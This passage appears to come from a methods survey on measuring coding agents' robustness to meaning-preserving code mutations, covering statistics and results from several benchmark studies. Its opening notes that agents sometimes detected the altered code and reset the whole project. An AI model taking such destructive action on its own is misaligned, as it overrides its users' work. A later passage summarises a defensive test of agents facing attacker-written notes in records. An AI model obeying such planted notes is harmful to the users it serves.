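Decoys made detection more likely, and without limits on them, agents frequently recognized that someone had altered the code and reset the whole project. Mahmud and colleagues therefore capped the decoys at five keywords and ten files. The caps made the mutants less conspicuous but also milder, so the measured effect depends partly on how well the mutations are hidden. Evaluators could also include the altered code in the project's first visible commit, so that the history doesn't show the change.

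### Average effects and worst cases

An evaluator can estimate an agent's average success rate on mutants by drawing them at random, as Mahmud and colleagues do. To estimate how badly the agent could do in the worst case, the evaluator could instead try many mutants and keep those that lower its success rate the most.

Average and worst-case degradation can differ greatly. Suppose an agent solves a seed task 90% of the time. It has the same success rate on 95% of the possible mutants, but only a 10% success rate on the other 5%. Its average success rate on mutants is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%, so the average degradation is 4 points, while the worst-case degradation is 80 points. A random sample of 20 mutants would contain none of the damaging ones 36% of the time, so random sampling can miss the worst case.

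An average is the better guide when the changes an agent will encounter are unrelated to its weaknesses, as with ordinary differences in programming style. But the average depends on the sampler. Mahmud and colleagues wrote a small programming language for describing mixtures of mutations, such as routine tidying or misleading code near the bug, and each mixture would have its own average. They tested only one general-purpose mixture, because even that took 2,160 runs for each combination of model and scaffold.

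The worst case matters more when somebody may be trying to make the agent fail. Shahriyar and colleagues use a strict score that counts a task only if the agent succeeds on every valid version. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B a warning not to trust notes in the records, and it completed all 64 original tasks and all 832 versions with harmless edits. When the researchers included versions with notes written by an attacker, success also required not doing what the attacker wanted, and the model succeeded on every version of only five of the 64 tasks.

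Such strict scores are very sensitive to chance. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 20 mutants and tries each once, it will fail at least one 88% of the time, even though all the mutants are equally hard. Shahriyar and colleagues ran each version only once, at temperature 0, so chance may have affected their score too. An evaluator who searches for a worst case should rerun the mutant that looks most damaging and base the estimate only on the new runs, because that mutant was selected because it failed the first time.

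## Comparing mutated runs with unmutated reruns

Even when a mutant is fair, an agent may fail it by chance. One SWE-bench task reports that SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, has the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave this task to the model Kimi-K2 in the scaffold OpenHands, and the agent passed. It failed when they added "How are you doing today?" before the request. The greeting may have distracted the agent, but the agent might also have failed a second run of the original request.

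### A pass followed by a failure

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p and a mutation has no effect on that probability. The chance that the agent passes the seed task and then fails the mutant is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.5 and still 9% when p is 0.9. Averaged over all tasks, this chance equals the run variance w.

For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, w is about 0.06 on SWE-bench Verified. If an evaluator ran all 500 tasks twice without changing anything, about 30 would pass the first time and fail the second. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, about 55 would. If the evaluator used harmless mutants for the second run, about as many tasks would go from passing to failing, and the evaluator might blame the mutation for all of them.

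The same problem occurs in robotics. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a routine that takes over when a simulated robot arm gets stuck. On a task that involves hitting a block with a hammer, 63.5% of failed attempts succeeded when repeated with the routine. On a plain rerun without it, 43.2% of the failed attempts also succeeded, and 36.8% of the originally successful attempts failed. The routine raised the success rate by 13.5 points, but most of the apparent rescues would have happened without it.

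Chance failures and chance recoveries cancel out on average. In the Devstral-2 example, about 30 other tasks would fail the first run and pass the second. Single pairs of runs on many tasks can therefore estimate the average degradation, although they can't show which tasks the mutation affected. An evaluator who counts only the passes that turned into failures will overestimate the degradation, because that count leaves out the chance recoveries.

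The same error occurs if the evaluator mutates only the tasks that the agent solved on its first run and takes 100% as the baseline. The share of solved tasks that fail on a plain rerun is w divided by the success rate, or about 10% for Devstral-2 and a third for DeepSWE-preview. DeepSWE-preview would therefore appear to lose about 33 points even if the mutation had no effect. Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved but avoided this error by measuring the baseline with new runs.

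### The matched design

A matched design compares many runs of each seed task with runs on many of its mutants, all with the same configuration. A task's degradation is its success rate on the seed task minus its success rate on the mutants, and the benchmark's result is the average degradation across tasks. Mahmud and colleagues ran each seed task 20 times and 20 of its mutants once each.

The evaluator should calculate degradation for each task before averaging, because some tasks allow fewer mutants than others. Suppose an agent solves an easy task in 18 of 20 seed runs and on 18 of 20 mutants, and a hard task in 6 of 20 seed runs and on 3 of 10 mutants. The degradation is zero on both tasks. If the evaluator pooled all the runs, the success rate would be 60% (24 of 40) on the seed tasks and 70% (21 of 30) on the mutants. The mutations would seem to help only because the hard task has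 fewer mutants.

Seed runs and mutant runs should also take place over the same period. Sheng and colleagues ran the unmodified robot policy on the hammer task in 11 rounds of 324 attempts each, with identical code. The best and worst rounds differed by 14.5 points, whereas a gap of about 9 would be expected by chance if the attempts were independent. They did not find the cause. If an evaluator ran all the seed tasks in one round and all the mutants in another, this drift could look like degradation. Mixing the two kinds of run in random order prevents this.

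### Many mutants or many runs of each

With a budget of 20 mutant runs per task, an evaluator could run 20 mutants once each or 4 mutants 5 times each. To see which is better, suppose the evaluator draws M mutants of a task at random and runs each K times.

Each mutant has its own probability of success, and the mutant variance v is the variance of these probabilities. One mutant's observed success rate can differ from the average over all possible mutants for two reasons. The mutant may be easier or harder than average, which contributes v, and its K runs vary by chance, which contributes w/K. Here w is the run variance averaged over the task's mutants. Averaging over M mutants divides both by M:

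variance of the mutant average = v/M + w/(M × K)

The term with w depends only on the total number of runs, however the evaluator divides them. The term with v depends only on the number of different mutants. If the total is fixed at n = M × K, the formula becomes:

variance of the mutant average = (K × v + w) / n

This grows with K unless v is zero, so K = 1 is best. A run on a new mutant samples chance variation, as a repeat on an old mutant would, but it also samples the variation between mutants. One run per mutant also introduces no bias, because the expected result of a single run is that mutant's true probability of success.

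The table gives the standard error for 20 runs when v = 0.02 and w = 0.15.

| Runs per mutant (K) | Mutants (M) | v/M | w/(M × K) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0075 | 9.2 points |
| 2 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.0075 | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.0075 | 16.6 points |

An experiment on multiple-choice questions points to the same conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to spend a fixed budget on the exam benchmark MMLU. Adding questions helped until none were left. After that, spreading further calls over different prompt wordings reduced the error to about half that with one wording.

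The seed runs add their own error. In the example, v and w add up to 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 78%. If the agent solves the seed task equally often, 20 seed runs also have a standard error of 9.2 points, so the standard error of that task's degradation is √(9.2² + 9.2²), or 13 points. Splitting 40 runs equally is close to optimal when the two success rates are similar. With 10 seed runs and 30 mutants, the standard error would be 15 points.

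Averaging over 28 tasks like this one reduces the error to 13/√28, or about 2.5 points. That figure applies only to those 28 tasks, and an estimate for a wider population must also account for how much degradation varies between tasks.

### What one run per mutant cannot show

Suppose an agent solves 16 of 20 mutants, each run once. The agent might always solve 80% of all possible mutants and never solve the other 20%, so v is 0.16 and w is 0. Or it might have an 80% chance of solving every mutant, so v is 0 and w is 0.16. In both cases, each randomly drawn mutant has an 80% chance of producing a pass, independently of the others, so running each mutant once can't distinguish the two cases, even with a million mutants.

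If an agent always fails on particular mutants, a developer can look for the feature that causes the failures. When it sometimes fails on every mutant, there may be no such feature, and retrying may be enough.

Seed reruns don't settle whether an agent failed a mutant because of its transformations or by chance, because they measure chance variation only on the seed task. Checking whether the failed mutants share a transformation may help. In Mahmud and colleagues' design, each mutant contains three of 14 transformations. If an agent failed four mutants by chance alone, the probability that all four shared a transformation would be only about 3%. However, such coincidences will sometimes occur in a study with dozens of tasks.

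Running each mutant more than once shows directly whether the agent's results vary because of the mutations or because of randomness between runs. If the agent has an 80% chance of passing every mutant, two runs of the same mutant will disagree 32% of the time. If it always passes some mutants and always fails the others, repeated runs will never disagree. With ten mutants run twice each, the agent with an 80% chance of passing would have only a 2% chance of showing no disagreement.

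The evaluator can estimate v and w with the method used earlier for tasks, replacing tasks with mutants. Zhou and colleagues note that such an estimate of the variance between units can be negative when the true value is near zero. This is a risk here because v may be small. With v = 0.02 and w = 0.15, running ten mutants of one task twice each gives an estimate of v with a standard error of about 0.06, three times v itself. Pooling 28 such tasks reduces the standard error to about 0.01.

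### When to run mutants more than once

An evaluator needs more than one run per mutant to estimate v or to identify a particular mutant that the agent can't solve. Suppose an agent has a 78% chance of solving each of 20 mutants. With three runs per mutant, there is a 19% chance that the agent will fail at least one mutant all three times by bad luck. With five runs each, the chance is about 1%. The evaluator can save runs by running every mutant once and then rerunning only the failures, as long as the first results don't count toward the new estimates.

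Repeats also make sense when the mutants are a fixed set. Honarvar and colleagues generate the same 24 versions of every security challenge. An average over exactly those versions has no sampling error from v. The remaining error comes from variation between runs of the same version, and running all 24 again reduces it.

Expensive mutants are another reason to run each mutant more than once. The earlier cost formula applies with v in place of b, so the best K is √((w/v) × (T/C)), where T is the cost of making and checking a mutant and C is the cost of a run. In the example, w/v is 7.5. If a person must check each mutant and this costs as much as three runs, the best K is about five. If a program makes each mutant for a tenth of the cost of a run, the best K is one.

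An evaluator can also repeat only part of an experiment. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), running every setting three times would have cost about $7,500. The researchers instead ran all eight baseline settings and nine of the 24 modified ones three times each. They ran the other 15 once and judged those results against the variation they had measured.

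This shortcut works for yes/no results on mutants. A yes/no result with a 78% average has a variance of 0.17 regardless of how that variance is split between v and w, so mutants run once each vary no more than seed runs with the same success rate. The average doesn't determine the variance of measures such as cost or number of steps, so mutants may vary more than seed reruns on those measures.

### An interval for the average degradation

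Mahmud and colleagues calculate the interval for average degradation with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment many times. Suppose an agent solved a seed task in 18 of 20 runs and solved 15 of its 20 mutants. The bootstrap simulates 20 new seed runs with a 90% chance of success and 20 new mutant runs with a 75% chance, then subtracts the mutant success rate from the seed success rate. It does this for every task and averages the differences. After 20,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

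The tasks stay the same throughout, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It includes uncertainty from the choice of mutants only because each mutant ran once. If four mutants each ran five times, treating the 20 results as independent would give a standard error of 9.2 points instead of 11.2. The evaluator would have to resample whole mutants to get an interval of the right width.

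This bootstrap also assumes that an agent that solved a task in all 20 runs will always solve it, although an agent with a 95% chance of success would produce that record 36% of the time. Over many tasks the effect is small. The simulated variance is on average 19/20 of the true value, which makes the interval about 2.5% too narrow. With only three runs per condition, the interval would be 18% too narrow.

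An evaluator can resample the tasks to account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *EviCraft* (2026), which tests agents in Minecraft, resamples game worlds. Each model plays five times in each of ten worlds under each condition, starting from identical snapshots. For each world, the paper averages the five repeats and subtracts one condition's average from the other's. It then resamples the ten differences.

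Ten is a small sample to bootstrap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of interval on small evaluations and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting. For paired yes/no data, none of them reached its stated reliability, even with 100 items. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap below 100 items and recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes/no results, and Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

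### What 20 runs can show about one task

For a single task, the bootstrap can fail completely. If the agent passes all 20 seed runs and all 20 mutants, the bootstrap interval has zero width. For individual tasks, Mahmud and colleagues therefore use Newcombe intervals, which combine a separate Wilson interval for each success rate. A Wilson interval allows for failures that did not occur in the sample, so 20 successes in 20 runs give a range of 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that Wilson and Bayesian intervals remain reliable in small samples, while the usual intervals based on the normal curve do not.

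Let s be the success rate on the seed task, with a Wilson interval from s₁ to s₂, and let m be the success rate on the mutants, with an interval from m₁ to m₂. The Newcombe interval is:

lower limit = (s − m) − √((s − s₁)² + (m₂ − m)²)

upper limit = (s − m) + √((s₂ − s)² + (m − m₁)²)

The table gives some results for 20 runs per condition.

| Seed runs solved | Mutants solved | Degradation | 95% interval, in points |
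|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | −16.1 to 16.1 |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | −0.1 to 41.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 25 | 3.8 to 46.9 |
| 14 | 8 | 30 | −0.6 to 53.8 |
| 14 | 7 | 35 | 4.2 to 57.9 |

An agent that solves every seed run must drop by 25 percentage points before the interval excludes zero, and an agent that solves 70% must drop by 35. Smaller drops take far more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% on one task, each condition needs (2.80/0.1)² × (0.09 + 0.16) = 196 runs.

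Mahmud and colleagues tested 432 combinations of task and configuration, and only 14 had intervals that excluded zero. At a 5% error rate, up to about 22 intervals would exclude zero by chance if no mutation had any effect, and at least two of the 14 were improvements. Their evidence for degradation comes from the averages over tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether the task in one of those 14 combinations is really sensitive to mutation needs to run it again.

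Effects whose intervals narrowly exclude zero are often fragile. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a study of robot policies under combined disturbances, reports one net effect of −7.0 points with an interval from −13.5 to −0.5. In an independent repeat, the estimate shrank to −3.0. The interval for another apparently significant effect also included zero in the repeat, while the larger effects held up.

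### "No significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

An interval that includes zero may also include a large degradation. Even the agent that passed all 20 seed runs and all 20 mutants could degrade by up to 16 points on that task. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* warns that scientists across many fields still report such results as "no effect", although a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect.

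No experiment can prove that degradation is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, called two one-sided tests. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then runs one test to rule out a drop at least that large and another to rule out an equally large gain. If both succeed at the 5% level, the results are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

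Suppose a company would choose a different agent if the degradation were 3 points or more. The table uses 3 points as the margin and shows four possible results.

| Degradation | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | −2.4 to 5.4 | −1.8 to 4.8 | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Equivalent |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.5 to 2.5 | A real drop, but too small to matter |
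| 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 to 10.9 | 3.7 to 10.3 | A drop that matters |

An evaluator who checked only for significance would report "no significant drop" for both of the top results, but only one of them is reassuring.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) explains that the evaluator must base the equivalence margin on the intended use and fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator could always pick a margin just wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the narrowest margin that each of its results would satisfy, but presents these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence.

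*WitnessGym* (2026) tests whether AI judges can tell planted software bugs from real ones, and counts accuracy between 45% and 55% as equivalent to guessing. Both judges met this standard on the main measures. On one extra measure, one judge's interval reached 55.25%, slightly above the limit, so *WitnessGym* does not claim equivalence there.

Sheng and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 5 points and reported "no difference detected" whenever an interval included zero but extended beyond the margin. They point out that 5 points is more than a third of the only effect they found, so results they call "equivalent" may still differ.

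Evaluators often care only about drops in score, which they can check with a one-sided *non-inferiority test*. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, tests whether an agent with a smaller budget is less than 2 points worse than one with a full budget. *CoVeR* set this margin before the main experiment. It also tried a stricter margin of 1 point, but the sample was too small to resolve that difference on one of the datasets.

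Showing equivalence usually takes more runs than finding a large drop. For 28 tasks with success rates near 78%, as in the earlier example, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 42 seed runs and 42 mutants per task if the mutations have no effect at all. A margin of 3 points takes about 116 of each, or almost 6,500 runs in total. Tasks that the agent almost always solves need fewer runs.

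### Comparing outputs and actions

Two agents whose performance degrades equally may respond to mutations very differently, so Raj and colleagues measure how much an agent's outputs and actions vary. They tested GPT-5-mini in the Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, 64 data-processing tasks from Spider2-DBT, and 500 function-calling tasks from BFCL. They ran each prompt three times.

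Their output measure is a *U-statistic*, an average over every pair, or larger group, of results in a sample. Each pair of runs scores 1 if both have the same grade and 0 otherwise. If an agent passes four of five runs, six of the ten pairs agree, so the score is 0.6. This is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two new runs would agree. The earlier formula for pass^k is also a U-statistic, since it averages over every group of k runs. Raj and colleagues' framework also allows other scores, such as how similar two answers are in meaning.

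Agreement across mutants needs to be compared with agreement across plain reruns, just as success rates do. An agent that solves an unaltered task 80% of the time gets the same result in only 68% of pairs of reruns (0.8² + 0.2²). Raj and colleagues instead test whether agreement across mutants is perfect. A single disagreement already disproves that, so the test adds nothing. Plain reruns would often disagree too, since Bjarnason and colleagues found mixed results on identical tasks even at temperature 0. The test therefore can't show that a mutation had an effect.

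One follow-up experiment used the majority result of 12 seed runs as each task's baseline and compared the mutants with it. This removes chance variation from the baseline but leaves it in the mutant runs. If an agent solves a seed task 80% of the time, the baseline is very likely to be a pass, and a run on a harmless mutant would disagree with it 20% of the time.

Their test for action sequences does use reruns as a control. It requires at least two seed runs and two mutant runs per task and calculates a quantity called the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*:

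discrepancy = similarity among seed runs + similarity among mutant runs − 2 × similarity between seed and mutant runs

Each similarity is an average over pairs of runs. If the mutation doesn't change the agent's behavior, a seed run resembles a mutant run as much as it resembles another seed run, and the discrepancy is zero on average. For example, if all three similarities are 0.6, the discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If the similarity between seed and mutant runs is only 0.5, the discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The evaluator averages the discrepancy over tasks and checks whether the average is above zero by more than chance can explain.

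Raj and colleagues measure similarity in two ways. One compares how often the agent uses each tool. The other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. An agent that searches, reads, edits and tests uses the same tools equally often as one that reads, searches, edits and tests. But turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four actions, so their similarity in order is 0.5.

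In one mutation, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi-K2's success rate on SWE-bench Verified was only 25.3%. Its similarity score was 0.93 for the mix of tools but 0.55 for their order, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.97 and 0.58. Raj and colleagues conclude that both agents chose similar tools but struggled to put them in the right order. That conclusion may be too strong, because fetching the report adds steps that any successful agent would have to take, and identical runs also diverge early. A score of 0.55 therefore doesn't show by itself that the agent did anything wrong.

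When the researchers gave more weight to later actions, GPT-5-mini's score for order under this mutation rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so most of the variation was in the early exploration. A similar weighting lowered Kimi-K2's score on Spider2-DBT from 0.43 to 0.36, so those runs differed more toward the end.

These measures can help locate a problem, but they don't replace the success rate, because an agent that fails every time has perfect agreement. The action measures also record only which tool the agent called, so two calls to the same tool with different arguments count as identical.

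### What a report should include

Other researchers can check a comparison between seed tasks and mutants if the report states:

- the full configuration, and the dates and order of the seed and mutant runs;
- how the evaluators chose the seed tasks, and whether the baseline includes any runs they used to choose them;
- how they made and checked the mutants, and which ones they excluded;
- the number of seed runs, mutants and runs per mutant for each task;
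- the result of every run, including crashes, with a label for its task and mutant;
- how they averaged the results, and whether their intervals cover the choice of runs, mutants or tasks;
- the number of comparisons they made, and any equivalence margin, with the reason for it and the date they fixed it.

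## Results in code repair and security challenges

Meaning-preserving mutations lower agents' success rates in code repair only slightly on average. Mahmud and colleagues measured the effect on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They ran Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, the single-agent mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, in which a main agent can hand work to subagents. The four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks gave 16 configurations. With 20 seed runs and 20 mutants per task in each configuration, the experiment took 17,280 attempts.

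The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations and rose by less than a point in the other three. The 95% interval excluded zero in six of the 13 that fell. The average drop across all 16 was 2.2 points.

The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the mutations had no effect, about one of the 16 intervals would exclude zero, and 13 or more of the 16 averages would fall only about 1% of the time. The success rate also fell more often than it rose on individual tasks, dropping in 144 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration and rising in 79.

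### Three tasks behind the largest drop

The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two-thirds of it. Opus lost 50 points on a task from the chat program Element Web and 35 points on each of two tasks from Open Library, an online book catalogue. On the other 23 tasks, it lost an average of 2.4 points.

The 50-point drop on Element Web is puzzling. It is too large to be chance with 20 runs per condition, but Element Web is mostly TypeScript, and the sampler rewrites only Python. Strange Python code elsewhere in the project could still have distracted the agent. Or something else may have changed between the two sets of runs. The researchers complete all the seed runs for each task before starting on the mutants, so a change in the hosted model or the server would look like an effect of the mutation. Without this task,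 the average drop for that configuration would be about 5 points.

Some of the large changes were improvements. On a task from the charting library Seaborn, MiniMax in OpenCode scored 55 points higher on the mutants than on the seed task, and Qwen in mini-SWE-agent scored 35 points higher. No task became harder in all eight combinations of model and scaffold.

### Rankings that reverse between scaffolds

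A model that is robust to mutation in one scaffold may not be in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop in the study in mini-SWE-agent, but the smallest of the four models in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged" frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the model, scaffold and tasks together, not of the model alone.

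Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. If the run variance w is 0.06, roughly the value for Devstral-2 on the full SWE-bench Verified, the average drop for one configuration has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 16 averages would then have a standard deviation of about the same size even if every configuration had the same true degradation. The published averages have a standard deviation of at least 2 points, so chance could account for up to half of the variance between them. Qwen's change of 5.3 points between scaffolds is about 2.6 standard errors of the difference and is probably real. MiniMax's change of 2.2 points is only about one standard error.

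The same caution applies to the finding that the simpler scaffold is more robust. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Success rate on seed tasks | Degradation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.20% | 1.88 |
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 |

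Assuming the same run variance, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 1 point. The gap between scaffolds is 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and neither is clearly larger than chance would produce. Opus also accounts for most of the drop in the third row, since the other three models lost only about 0.3 points on average.

The mutations barely changed the ranking of the models by success rate. In three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, the ranking was the same on the mutants as on the seed tasks. In the fourth, MiniMax and Qwen, which had been only 0.2 points apart, swapped places.

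### Solved tasks that cost more

Mutations raised token costs more consistently than they lowered success rates. Mahmud and colleagues compared the costs of solved runs only, so that long failed runs would not distort the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, costs rose in all eight configurations, from 4.0% for Opus in mini-SWE-agent to 22.9% for MiniMax in OpenCode, and every interval excluded zero. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode but hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent.

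The agents took more steps on many mutants, but the average increase was at most 9.9% in any configuration. The rest of the added cost came from more expensive steps. In 13 of the 16 configurations, the model received more input per step, as would happen if the agent were reading longer files.

Opus, by contrast, took about 20% fewer steps on the mutants in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, but each step contained more than twice as much output. The number of steps fell by 6% to 39% on every task. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell by only 1.3%. The researchers interpret this as Opus packing more into each action. But because the shift was so uniform and appeared on only one benchmark, it could also come from a change in how the provider served the model, especially since the seed runs came before the mutant runs.

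### How mutated code misled the agents

The runs that the researchers read closely suggest that one reason some attempts failed was difficulty finding the right code. On one Open Library task, Opus searched for a keyword from the bug report and got so many matches from inserted decoys that it lost track of the relevant code. A person using the same search would get the same decoys, so the harder search contributed to this failure, along with any reliance on familiar code.

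Agents also misread test results. In one case, a test failed because of an error in Kimi's patch, but Kimi dismissed the failure because a text string split by the mutation seemed a plausible cause.

### No clear drop in two Java projects

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found no significant drop in performance after metamorphic changes, which should leave a program's behavior the same. The experiment used 25 tasks from two Java projects and two commercial agents, Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.1-codex). Each task had an original version and three mutants. The first mutant had new names for classes, methods and variables, about 900 per task. The second also had rewritten loops and conditions, and the third had both of these changes plus reordered methods.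 The agents attempted each version ten times.

Claude Code scored 1.6 to 2.6 points higher on the mutants than on the originals, and Codex's score changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. None of these differences was significant. Most of Claude Code's apparent gain came from having fewer runs that scored zero because the code did not compile. This happened in about ten runs on the originals and four on the renamed versions. If both versions were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time.

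Drăgoi also tested, for each task, whether an agent's scores on the mutants were equivalent to its scores on the originals, within a margin of 2.5 points. They were equivalent for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. The results for the remaining tasks were inconclusive. Drăgoi therefore describes the agents as robust in practice but does not claim to have proved it.

The thesis's scoring method weakens this evidence. SWE-bench counts an attempt as solved only if every required test passes, but the thesis uses the percentage of tests that pass. Most of the tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, and many of these check features that already worked. If a task has 200 tests and only two cover the requested change, a patch that compiles but does nothing useful scores 99%. A complete failure would fall within the 2.5-point margin. Drăgoi chose that margin because it was smaller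 than the variation between runs, rather than because a smaller loss would be harmless to a user.

Scores varied widely between runs, with an average standard deviation on a single task of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Token use varied even more. On one mutant, Codex got the same score in all ten runs but used anywhere from 1.7 million to 19.1 million tokens. Both agents appeared to search and read more on the most heavily altered versions, but the only significant increase was a 15.7% rise in the lines that Claude Code read, based on the 13 tasks with complete logs.

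The thesis contrasts its results with an earlier study of language models that wrote repairs without tools, in which similar mutations lowered success by 4.1% to 16.0%. Agents may be less affected by superficial changes because they can search the code and run tests. But the agents also used newer models and attempted different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much the tools contributed.

### Shorter requests

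Mutating a request often removes information from it. Benchmark issues usually contain more detail than people give an agent in practice. Saving SWE-bench, an earlier project, rewrote issues to resemble real users' requests, but it changed several features at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) separated the content of a request from its style. They studied 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents and found that 88% contained only a statement of the problem, alone or with a little context. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse. They then made several versions of 381 benchmark tasks, keeping the code and the reference solution the same. For example, a long bug report might become "this crashes on empty input, fix it."

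Success rates for the seven tested models fell by an average of 6.4 points with the realistic requests, with drops ranging from 4.0 to 8.0 points. Success fell by about 9 points on bug fixes and about 4 on feature requests. For bug fixes, stating the desired behavior raised success by about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. For feature requests, explaining the motivation raised success by up to 7 points. Changing only the style, such as from formal to casual, had small effects that varied by model.

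Those style changes are meaning-preserving mutations, but removing the description of the desired behavior changes the request's meaning. Suppose a user reports that a function crashes on an empty list. The function could reasonably return an empty result or raise a clear error, but the hidden tests may accept only one. If the project's documentation or similar functions show which behavior is expected, the short request is harder but still fair. Otherwise, the agent has to guess, and a failure is weak evidence about its ability to repair code.

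*AM-Bench* (2026) describes agents working on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. After the researchers removed a constraint from one task's request, 49 of 60 runs finished the job but broke the constraint, and none succeeded. *TestJack* (2026), a method for finding faults in coding benchmarks, attributes a failure to the request and does not count it against the agent if it is unclear whether the solution had to meet an unstated requirement.

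Shorter requests can also make a benchmark fairer. The ticket behind django-9296 contains the three-line method that solves the problem, so an agent given the full text doesn't have to work out the solution. Removing that hint makes the task a better test of programming. Shorter requests are also closer to what users type, even if some tasks become impossible to get right except by luck. A company that wants to know how often its employees will get a working patch from a brief request may want to include those tasks. An evaluator measuring sensitivity to wording should leave them out, or check that a programmer with only the short request and the project can work out what the tests require.

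Splitting up a request is another way to make it realistic without removing anything. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) split the issue in each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages that together contained every original requirement. They tested four models in mini-SWE-agent, with three runs of each condition. The split requests cost about twice as much. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between runs. They did not test the differences for significance.

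### Changes halfway through a task

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported much larger drops on SWE-Shift, their benchmark of tasks that change while the agent is working. They tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold, including several models newer than those in the other code repair studies. The benchmark has 120 scenarios, and each can branch into an unchanged and a changed continuation at nine points. All 17 combinations did worse after the change. For five of them, the table shows how often the changed continuation succeeded when the unchanged one did.

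| Model | Success without a change | Success after a change | Successes retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |

Branching from a saved state removes all variation from before the change, but the changed and unchanged continuations can still differ by chance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. A second unchanged continuation from each saved state would have served as a rerun control.

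Even so, chance cannot explain a retention rate as low as GPT-6 Astra's 30.2%. Suppose the changes had no effect, so that both continuations from a given state had the same probability of success. If that probability were 67.4% for every state, the agent would retain 67.4% of its successes. If some states were easier than others, it would retain more, because its successes would be concentrated in the easy states.

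The drop measures adaptation to a changed task, and grading is also stricter after the change. In one case, an agent working on the machine-learning library scikit-learn passed the original task's checks but failed, partly because it did not look up the current information again after its last edit. No agent succeeded in both continuations in any scenario where a tool or session changed or the agent had outdated evidence.

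For the five models tested with larger budgets, raising the limit from 4 million to 16 million tokens increased the share of paired successes by less than 0.3 points. Notifying the agent of the change, showing it the current state and removing the old conversation added between 6.0 and 8.7 points.

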